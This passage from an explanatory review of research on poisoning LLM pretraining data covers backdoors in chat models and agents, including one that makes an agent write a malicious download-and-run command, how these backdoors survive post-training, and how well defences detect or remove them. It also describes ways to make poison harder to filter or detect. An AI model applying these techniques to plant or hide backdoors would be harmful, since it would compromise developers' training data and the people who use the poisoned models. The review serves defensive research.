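If a developer rewrote the whole corpus this way, getting 250 documents with a planted claim into it would take about 285,000 pages instead of 186,000. For random characters, it would take about 15.5 million. The finding that 250 documents are enough comes from gibberish poison, so it may not apply to a developer who rewrites the data. Graf and colleagues tested only one rewriting model and one style. A developer who rewrites only part of the corpus would also leave the poison in the rest.

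### Planted text in real corpora

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also looked for the output of such tools in real data. They checked eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed and found 564 distinct documents from three of them in Common Crawl in the first half of 2026. Of these, 14 came from Poison Fountain and 495 from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages.

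A page in Common Crawl still has to pass a developer's filters, so the researchers searched the more than 443 million documents in the released FineWeb dataset that came from two 2025 crawls. Those crawls had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and one was in FineWeb. The reproduced FineWeb pipeline had kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages, which predicts that 1.08 of the 36 would survive.

This is a rare check of a simulated pipeline against a real corpus, but one page is little evidence. If the true survival rate were 10%, the search would still find at most one page about 11% of the time. Nepenthes pages are also nonsense meant to waste a crawler's time, so finding one doesn't show that anyone has planted a working backdoor.

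Spammers seem to have put far more text into training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, examined the vocabulary of GPT-4o. A phrase usually becomes a single token only if it is very common in the text used to build the vocabulary. The researchers classed 46.6% of the tokens with more than two Chinese characters as polluted, mostly with gambling and pornography. They estimated from the position of one performer's name in the vocabulary that related pages made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. They could not check this against the data itself, and OpenAI may have built the vocabulary from different text than it used to train the model.

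State media can make up an even larger share of the data in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state-media articles in the FineWeb datasets, which made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 article in *Nature*, found text scripted by the Chinese state in training datasets. Such text was more than ten times as common as text from Chinese Wikipedia, according to Prospect's *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*. These findings show that one organised group of publishers can supply much of a model's training data in a language. They aren't evidence of a deliberate attack on models, because governments publish these articles openly for human readers.

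Chatbots' answers are weaker evidence about their training data. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the answers it examined. But chatbots can find such sites through live search, so the claims need not have been in the training data. The *Nature* article has more direct evidence. According to Hendrix's *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (2026), its researchers got commercial models to reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media.

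## Measuring whether poison survives post-training

Poison in the pretraining data first affects the base model, which is the model before any post-training. Most users only use a version that the developer has post-trained on a smaller dataset, which is better checked and harder for outsiders to tamper with. An experiment that stops after pretraining therefore doesn't measure the danger to users.

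Researchers have found that post-training can either raise or lower a trigger's success rate. If a trigger works on 40% of prompts in the base model but only 5% after post-training, a test of the base model would overstate the danger. The rate could also rise from 3% to 50%, because the base model had learned the planted behaviour but couldn't yet follow the format of the test.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers in example conversations. Many developers then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two answers to the same request more probable relative to the other. For agents, they often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 documents but did not test whether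 it would survive these stages.

### Four planted behaviours in chat models

*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) was the first study to poison pretraining data and then test the models after post-training. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 0.1% of the tokens (100 million) were poison. They then applied SFT and DPO with clean data meant to make the models helpful and safe, and compared the poisoned models with unpoisoned ones of the same size.

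They planted four behaviours in separate models and scored each in a different way.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Score | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Share of answers with a perplexity above 100 according to another model | Up to 100% with the trigger |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be secret | Yes | Largest share of the prompt repeated in any of ten answers | More leakage than from a hand-written attack on clean models, except at the smallest size |
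| Answering harmful requests | Yes | Share of answers that a judge model classed as unsafe | No consistent difference from clean models |
| Favouring one product or one false claim over its rival | No | Whether the model finds the attacker's answer more probable than the opposite one | A shift towards the attacker's answer |

The gibberish backdoor was also precise. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote gibberish no more often than the clean ones.

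The researchers measured how much of a prompt leaked by finding the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in the prompt and the answer, with gaps allowed, and dividing its length by that of the prompt. If an answer contains 40 tokens of a 50-token prompt in the right order, the leakage is 80%. Clean models can also leak prompts when someone asks cleverly, so the comparison with a hand-written attack measures what the attacker gains from the poison.

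For the biased comparisons, the researchers used 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, and tested each pair with ten questions that they had kept out of the poison. Their score compares the probabilities of the two answers and does not measure what the model would write. A tiny shift therefore counts as a success if the two answers are almost equally probable under a clean model, while a large shift does not count if the true answer remains slightly more probable.

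Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training. By that standard, three of the four attacks persisted at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The standard is low, since a backdoor that nearly always works and a change in preferences count as the same result.

The researchers then lowered the poisoning rate for the gibberish attack. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and still clearly persisted at 0.001%, which is a million poisoned tokens. That is a little more than twice the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so at least for gibberish, a backdoor does not seem to need vastly more poison to survive post-training than to be planted.

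It is unclear how much these results would vary between training runs. The researchers planned to release 105 saved models, one for each combination of seven poisoning settings, five model sizes and three stages of training, which suggests they used a single seed.

### Did safety training remove the jailbreak backdoor?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training overwrote the backdoor for harmful requests, but their evidence doesn't rule out that pretraining never planted it properly. They scored only the post-trained models and give just a few examples from the base models. In those examples, the poisoned 7-billion-parameter models repeated the prompt and favoured the attacker's product almost perfectly, but the answer to a harmful request was rambling.

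The models may also have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. They trained on about 5% as much data as the original models of the same design, and the largest averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the original. After post-training, the trigger still changed the models' answers drastically, often into incoherent text. So some of the poison's effect survived post-training, but a judge that checks only for unsafe content would miss it.

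The failure is therefore weak evidence that a more capable model would be safe, and Zhang and colleagues leave the question open. They cite earlier research in which safety training did not remove backdoors, although those researchers had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning after pretraining.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) later repeated part of the study in *Train Once, Answer All*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and ran ten unrelated experiments in the same training run to save money. One experiment used 235 million tokens of poison, about 0.11% of the data, to plant the gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors. The trigger again made the model leak much more of its prompts. They tested only the base model, so their results confirm that pretraining can plant these backdoors but don't show whether the backdoors survive post-training.

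### An agent tested after every stage

Hu and colleagues' backdoor makes an agent write a command to download and run an attacker's program. They trained their poisoned models further on clean data, with SFT on about 150,000 examples, DPO on 9,369 pairs of answers and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. They measured the backdoor after each stage of training.

They tested two types of trigger, a rare string and ordinary text. The rare string almost never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to place it in something the agent will read. The ordinary-text trigger is a kind of file path that can appear in the user's own request. The table gives Pass@32 on about 1,000 prompts for the stronger of the two poison designs at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, averaged over three seeds.

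| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Range across seeds at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% |
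| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

Testing only the base models would have missed most of the danger. With the ordinary-text trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter base models produced the command on at most 4.8% of prompts, but by the end of training all three did so on at least 24.4%. Testing only the base models would also have ranked the model sizes incorrectly, because the smallest model looked more vulnerable than the middle one.

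At 4 billion parameters, the result of such a test would have depended on the random seed. The three base models, trained with the same recipe but different seeds, ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%, so one researcher might have found almost nothing and another a serious backdoor.

Hu and colleagues attribute the base models' low figures to the chat template used in the test, which the models did not learn until SFT. This explanation fits the sharp rise after SFT, but the researchers did not check it by testing the base models in a format they already knew. DPO hardly changed the results, perhaps because its data covered harmful conversations rather than shell commands.

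### A weaker design and a single attempt

If the researchers had tested only their other poison design, which they adapted from Zhang and colleagues, the agents would have seemed safe. With the rare string, Pass@32 after the last stage was 0.0% to one decimal place at all three model sizes. With the ordinary-text trigger, it was 3.2% in the largest model and at most 0.3% in the others. These tests used the same models and amount of poison as those in the table. A design that works well for gibberish can therefore be a poor test of whether attackers could plant something more complex.

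The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. After the last stage, the stronger design's Pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, was much lower than its Pass@32, which counts a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds.

| Parameters | Pass@1, ordinary text | Pass@1, rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 1.8% |

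Hu and colleagues prefer Pass@32 because a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and with many users. But those encounters involve different requests, while Pass@32 repeats the same request 32 times. If 1,000 users of the largest model each encountered the trigger once, in requests like those in the test, about 509 would be expected to get the malicious command with the ordinary-text trigger and 18 with the rare string, based on Pass@1.

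The successes were also concentrated on certain prompts. One of the 4-billion-parameter models with the rare string had a Pass@1 of 3.96% and a Pass@32 of 20.0%. Pass@32 would have been about 73% if every prompt had been equally vulnerable. Among the 20% of prompts that worked at least once, about one attempt in five succeeded.

### How good are the controls?

The clean models went through the same post-training and never produced the command at any stage, so the poison is the cause. A program looked for the command in each output, which avoids most of the problems with judges. A language model also checked a sample of the counted commands, and rated 98.5% of those triggered by ordinary text and 93.7% of those triggered by the rare string as working. The scores count commands that a model wrote, which a product could still stop by asking the user for confirmation or running commands in an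 isolated environment.

It is harder to tell how much of the gap between the triggers comes from the triggers themselves, because the two tests also used different kinds of user request. The rare string appeared next to routine tasks such as searching for files, and the researchers removed any task that involved downloading or installing something, because such tasks might set off the behaviour by themselves. The ordinary-text trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural.

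The researchers ran the rare-string tasks without the trigger as a control, but they do not report running the set-up requests without the path. It is therefore unclear how much the behaviour depends on the path and how often a set-up request alone would trigger it. If the request alone were often enough, the backdoor would be less precise than it looks and easier for a developer to notice.

### When there is less poison

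In the 4-billion-parameter model, cutting the poison from 500,000 documents to 50,000 lowered Pass@32 for the rare-string trigger from 20.0% to 0.8%. With only 2,500 documents, Pass@32 was 1.4%. This small rise is probably noise, since the researchers trained one model at each amount. The same model never produced the command on these tasks without the trigger, so even 1.4% is a real effect.

With 250 documents, Hu and colleagues found no successes after post-training in any of five runs, which together covered all three model sizes and both triggers. This is consistent with the gibberish result, because the behaviour is more complex and the documents are much shorter. At roughly 200 tokens each, the 250 documents contain about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the amount in the gibberish experiment. Given these results, we can't assume that 250 documents are enough to plant a working backdoor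 in a finished agent.

### When larger models keep less

Graf and colleagues estimated how often planted comments reach a corpus, and also trained models on such comments. They found that supervised fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect from larger models than from smaller ones.

Their models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison favoured one company or product over a rival and needed no trigger. For each of three pairs of rivals, the researchers wrote 60 questions with answers, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. Like Zhang and colleagues, they checked which of two opposite answers had the higher probability under the model. They then applied SFT on clean chat and safety data, but no DPO or reinforcement learning.

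The clean models preferred the attacker's answer in 51% to 57% of comparisons rather than exactly 50%, so the table gives the rise over a clean model of the same size at the same stage. The poisoning rate is 0.1%.

| Parameters | Rise in the base model, in percentage points | Rise after SFT, in percentage points | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
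| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

In this case, a test of the base models would have greatly overstated the effect on users. It would also not have shown the difference between model sizes, because the base models all shifted by about the same amount.

The decline is less clear at lower poisoning rates. At 0.001%, the rise in the base models increased with model size, from 3.0 to 11.2 points. After SFT, it was 1.8 points in the smallest model and 2.3 in the largest, with a peak of 4.2 in between. The largest model kept a smaller share of the effect than the smallest, but the remaining effect was about the same size in both. With only 20 test questions for each pair of rivals, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

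Graf and colleagues also tested poison with no labels marking the question and the answer, which makes it harder for a filter to spot. Of the three formats they tested, this one had the largest effect on the smallest model after SFT, at 9.0 points. It had no effect on the largest model, where it was the least effective of the three.

The test format may partly explain why the base models gave such different results in the two studies. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the format of its own poison, which it had learned well, while Hu and colleagues used a chat template that their base models had not learned. Before post-training, the poison's effect looks strong in a familiar format, which leaves more for SFT to remove, but is hidden in an unfamiliar one. Researchers could check this by testing the same base models in both formats.

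Other evidence suggests that post-training doesn't always remove a general tendency. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining text about AI affected how often models behaved in misaligned ways, and that this effect persisted through post-training and further harmless fine-tuning. The study did not test a poisoning attack, and it measured misaligned behaviour rather than a preference between two companies.

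### What each study held fixed

Hu and colleagues concluded that larger models are more vulnerable after post-training, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect. These results are compatible because different factors stayed constant in the two studies as model size increased.

| Experiment | Pretraining data | Amount of poison | Poisoning rate | Effect in larger models after post-training |
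|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, main runs | 100 billion tokens at every size | 100 million tokens at every size | 0.1% | Stronger for prompt repetition, no clear trend for the rest |
| Hu and colleagues, main runs | 100 billion tokens at every size | 100 million tokens at every size | 0.1% | Stronger |
| Hu and colleagues, extra runs | Grows from 15 to 100 billion tokens | 50,000 documents at every size | Falls from 0.07% to 0.01% | No steady trend |
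| Graf and colleagues | Grows from 2.6 to 52 billion tokens | Grows from 2.6 to 52 million tokens | 0.1% | Weaker |

Training models of every size on the same data makes it easy to keep the poison constant, but larger models then get less training for their size. In the main experiment by Hu and colleagues, the smallest model had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest had 25. For Zhang and colleagues, the figure fell from about 166 to 14, below the usual 20, and they suggest that incomplete training may be why they saw no clear trend for most of their attacks. Halder and colleagues found that the damage poison does to a model's general quality depends on how far training has progressed as well as on size. They did not study backdoors, but if the same is true of backdoors, which it could be, part of the apparent effect of size would come from the amount of training.

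Most attackers can plant only a limited number of documents, however large the developer's next model is, so the comparison that matters to them keeps that number fixed while the model and its training data grow together. Only the extra runs by Hu and colleagues do this. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, Pass@32 after the last stage was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion.

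Each of these figures comes from a single model, so the peak in the middle may be due to chance. The 20.8% is more than twice the highest result from the three main runs at that size, even though those runs used ten times as much poison. Even so, the figures do not support the paper's statement that success rises with model size in every configuration. Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, based on the runs in which the amount of data stayed the same.

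The models also differ in size. Graf and colleagues found that the surviving share of the effect fell mainly between 65 and 709 million parameters, and Hu and colleagues' smallest model had 600 million. Persistence could fall with size at first and then rise, although there is no particular reason to expect this.

The models also had to learn different things. In the strongest experiment by Graf and colleagues, the largest model must have seen the same few dozen short texts thousands of times each. Hu and colleagues spread their poison over about half a million varied documents so that the behaviour would carry over to new situations. Although neither study tests this, larger models may be better at learning a general rule from varied text, and that rule may be harder for post-training to remove than memorised sentences.

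Research on backdoors planted during fine-tuning is also inconclusive. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which such backdoors survived further fine-tuning and larger models seemed more susceptible. Zhang and colleagues cite another study that found no clear link between model size and susceptibility. In all of this work, the attacker intervenes at a later stage of training, so less training remains that could remove the backdoor.

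To separate these causes, researchers would have to plant the same behaviour in models of several sizes, vary the amount of clean data and the number of poisoned documents independently, and repeat each combination with several random seeds. With four sizes, three amounts of clean data, three amounts of poison and three seeds, that would take 108 pretraining runs. Hu and colleagues needed 16 Nvidia H200 processors for four and a half days to pretrain one 4-billion-parameter model.

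## Testing defences against poisoning

A test without the trigger can miss a backdoor entirely. In a simple case from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a trigger phrase makes a small model agree with users' wrong suggestions about capital cities almost every time. Without the phrase, the model answers about 88% of the questions correctly, as an unpoisoned model would.

The same is true of more capable models. The largest poisoned agents trained by Hu and colleagues got the first token of a shell command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in roughly 800 models by fine-tuning and trained matching clean controls. The poisoned models' average accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the controls'. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, shifted by up to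 10%, which the researchers suggest could warn a defender. But they could only see the shift by comparing each model with its clean control, which someone who downloads a model from the internet doesn't have.

Researchers who test a defence therefore plant backdoors themselves, so that they know which models are poisoned and what the triggers are. A defence that detects most of these backdoors may still miss a different kind planted by an attacker. The amount of poison matters too. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which detectors' performance depended strongly on how intensely the model had been poisoned. In most of the ToxScreen models, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, whereas the gibberish backdoor in the largest model trained by Souly and colleagues needed only 0.00016% of the pretraining tokens, although rates from different stages of training are not directly comparable.

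### How often papers test defences

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 papers since 2018 that met its criteria. The table shows how many of them addressed each question.

| Question | Papers, out of 65 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Can people or programs detect the poisoned text or model? | 39 | 60% |
| Does the attack survive a defence? | 35 | 54% |
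| Does it survive further fine-tuning? | 23 | 35% |
| Does it survive a change of task? | 20 | 31% |

Almost half of the papers therefore give little idea of whether a defence would stop the attack. The others need careful reading, because the review covers papers that propose attacks, and the inventors of an attack have little reason to tune the defence they choose to test it against. An attack that survives a defence with its default settings may look stronger than it is.

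### Filtering text

ONION, the defence that the reviewed papers tested most often, looks for words whose removal makes a text more fluent. It works best when the trigger is an odd word inserted into a sentence. Fendley and colleagues report that nearly all the attacks tested against it remained effective. Some of these attacks used several trigger words, so removing one barely changed the text's fluency, and others used grammatical phrases or a particular writing style.

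Other filters flag training examples whose label does not fit the text. An attacker can avoid these filters by using only correct labels, but then has to poison more of the data. In one study the review cites, an attack with wrong labels reached a 90% success rate with 0.145% of the data poisoned, while an attack with correct labels needed 1.5% to reach the same rate. A perfect filter for wrong labels would have forced the attacker to poison about ten times as much data, but it would not have prevented the attack.

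Pretraining text has no labels to check, and the usual corpus filters remove poisoned and clean documents at similar rates. A filter built to find poison would need to catch nearly all of it, because a few hundred remaining poisoned documents can be enough for an attack. Hu and colleagues expect their stronger poison to be especially hard to filter, because it consists of ordinary prose and one of its triggers is an ordinary file path, but they did not test a filter on it.

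### Searching for the trigger

A defender who has the model's parameters can search for a string that sets off the backdoor. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find such strings. The organisers planted a different trigger in each of five copies of Llama 2 7B, at a poisoning rate of 25%, and asked participants for strings that would make the models answer harmful requests. A separate model scored the safety of the answers, and the organisers added up the average scores for the five models. Lower totals meant more harmful answers.

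| Strings added to the requests | Total score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Third-placed team's | −20.4 |
| Second-placed entrant's | −29.7 |
| Winning team's | −33.4 |
| Planted triggers | −37.7 |

The winners closed 91% of the gap between the results with no trigger and those with the planted triggers. The second-placed entrant recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark. Both compared the five models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model. The models had the same origin but different triggers, so the tokens whose embeddings in one model differed most from those in the others were probably part of that model's trigger. For four of the models, this reduced the winners' candidates from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62.

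The organisers point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several such models to compare. The third-placed team did not compare embeddings and covered only 65% of the distance. Its result is a better guide to what a defender with one suspect model could have achieved. All participants knew that every model had a backdoor, and the organisers had given hints about the triggers.

For one model, the winners found a string that produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original triggers could set off backdoored models. Such a string may be enough reason to reject a model, but it does not prove that someone planted a backdoor, because jailbreaks can work on clean models too.

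This problem affected ToxScreen's most successful method, which tries about 24,000 random tokens and ranks them by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. In one of the 28, 97% of the random tokens also worked, so ranking first could not identify the trigger. The researchers had also added the trigger to the list and tried each candidate in the position used in training. A defender searching for an unknown three-token trigger would face about $10^{13}$ combinations of the same tokens. Three gradient-based searches, which did not start from such a list, never recovered a planted trigger.

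*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger in advance. It relies on the model having memorised some of its poisoned training examples. The scanner gets the model to reproduce them, looks for strings that recur, and ranks these by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

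This is a strong result for a method that does not know the trigger, but 13 clean models are too few to measure the false-alarm rate, and its 95% Wilson interval extends to 23%. Even a much lower rate could be a problem for anyone who scans many models. If 10 of 10,000 models had backdoors and the scanner wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones, it would find about 9 of the 10 and raise about 500 false alarms.

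The scanner may also miss triggers that vary. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. This is evidence against relying on memorised examples to find such backdoors, but it does not show that Microsoft's scanner would miss this one, because the researchers did not run the remaining steps.

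### Looking inside the model

Other defences examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites controlled tests in which simple classifiers trained on activations detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these classifiers were trained without examples containing the trigger.

Many activation-based defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster from clean ones. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) confirmed this for a wide range of existing attacks on image classifiers, whose designers had no reason to prevent it. The paper then introduced attacks that weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's label during training and make the poisoned examples more varied. The backdoors still worked, but the clusters were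 harder to separate and defences that relied on them performed poorly.

Results on language models are similar. Fendley and colleagues report that CUBE, a defence that looks for unusual clusters, worked well when the trigger was a change of style. It had almost no effect on an attack that inserted several trigger words step by step, and little effect on one that used correct labels.

A backdoor can escape a particular detector even if nobody designed it to be hidden. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model. During pretraining, its developers had planted a harmless trigger that makes it switch from English to French. Classifiers that identify the language from the model's activations still classified it as English through the middle and late layers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from controls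 almost perfectly in a similar test, but its researchers knew the trigger and could look for the features that responded to it.

Hiding a backdoor from such detectors may make it less effective. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to keep their activations on clean text close to those of the original model. For backdoors that switch off refusals, this cut the average attack success rate from about 39% to about 9%. Backdoors that make answers negative in tone still worked about 68% of the time in three of the four models. In the fourth, the training destroyed the backdoor and roughly halved accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. The researchers do not report whether detectors missed the backdoors that survived.

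*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that looks for signs of a backdoor while a model is running. It uses a process that many services use to speed up a large model, in which a small model proposes tokens for the large one to check. The paper argues mathematically that an attacker who suppresses these signs must also weaken the backdoor. If the argument's assumptions hold in practice, it is better evidence than a list of failed attacks, because it also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

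### Training the backdoor away

Further training on clean data may remove a backdoor that nobody has found. Fendley and colleagues define an attack's persistence as

$$\text{persistence} = \text{ASR}(\delta(M)),$$

where $M$ is the poisoned model and $\delta$ is whatever the defender does to it. The reviewed papers disagree about how well clean training works. It completely removed one backdoor that responded to news headlines from after a certain date, but the review cites 11 papers in which attacks survived it. Two methods that combine fine-tuning with changes to the parameters did better. One deletes some parameters, and the other mixes the poisoned parameters with those of the original pretrained model. All four papers that tested either method found it effective.

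The design of the poison can determine the result of a test. After clean post-training, Hu and colleagues' largest agents had a Pass@32 of at most 3.2% for one poison design but up to 92.7% for the other.

A low attack success rate after training does not always show that the training removed a backdoor. With the rare-string trigger, the weaker design's Pass@32 did not exceed 1% at any stage, so there may have been no backdoor to remove. Testers therefore need to measure the attack success rate both before and after the defence, in a format the model already knows.

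The length of the clean training can also change which backdoor appears more persistent. When Souly and colleagues continued training three backdoored versions of Pythia on clean data, one backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

Another way to remove a backdoor is pruning, which means deleting parts of the network. In ToxScreen, removing half of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) cut the average success rate of refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, but the models' scores on a general knowledge test also fell by about a quarter. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) give a possible reason for such losses in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They compared the ten heads most important for a language-switching trigger with the ten most important for the output language in general. The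 two lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model, so removing the heads that a backdoor uses may also damage ordinary abilities.

With the backdoors that make answers negative, pruning 90% of the parts unexpectedly raised the measured attack success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing. The backdoor may have become stronger, or the judge, a small language model, may have mistaken broken text for negative text. Running the pruned clean controls through the same judge would help to settle this.

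### A certificate from voting

None of these tests shows whether a different attack would succeed. A partition-based certificate can rule out success for any attack that poisons only a limited number of samples. To get one, the developer divides the training data into separate parts (1,000, for example), trains one model on each part, and has the models vote on each answer. Each poisoned sample goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote.

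If 700 models vote for one answer and 200 for the runner-up, the lead is 500 votes. An attacker who turns one model from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. After 249 such changes the vote is 451 to 449, and the winner is still ahead. After 250 it is tied at 450. In general, $k$ poisoned samples cannot change the answer if

$$n_1 - n_2 > 2k,$$

where $n_1$ is the number of votes for the winner and $n_2$ the number for the runner-up.

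The proof requires that adding a sample to one part does not change the other parts or the models trained on them. The developer can ensure this by assigning each sample to a part based on its content alone and by fixing the random seeds. If the attacker replaces a sample instead of adding one, two parts may change, so each replacement counts as two changes.

Unlike the tests of detectors, the certificate doesn't depend on guessing the trigger or how the poison was designed. It also works if the data is already poisoned. If a developer sees a vote of 700 to 200 and no more than 249 samples have been added, clean data would have produced the same winner. As with randomised smoothing, the guarantee is cautious, because it assumes that a single poisoned sample can control a model's vote. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant the gibberish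 backdoor in any model.

Partitioning the training data is impractical for pretraining because each model would see only a thousandth of it. The largest training set used by Souly and colleagues had 260 billion tokens, so each part would contain 260 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 13 million parameters, a thousandth the size of the model they trained. Larger models would learn too little from so few tokens. Every answer would also require running all 1,000 models.

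The guarantee would also be small compared with the corpus. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models covers at most 499 poisoned samples. Covering the roughly 500,000 poisoned documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiment would take more than a million models. Models that write free text would also rarely give the same answer, so there would be no clear majority. The method is better suited to small classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels and can learn well from a fraction of the data.
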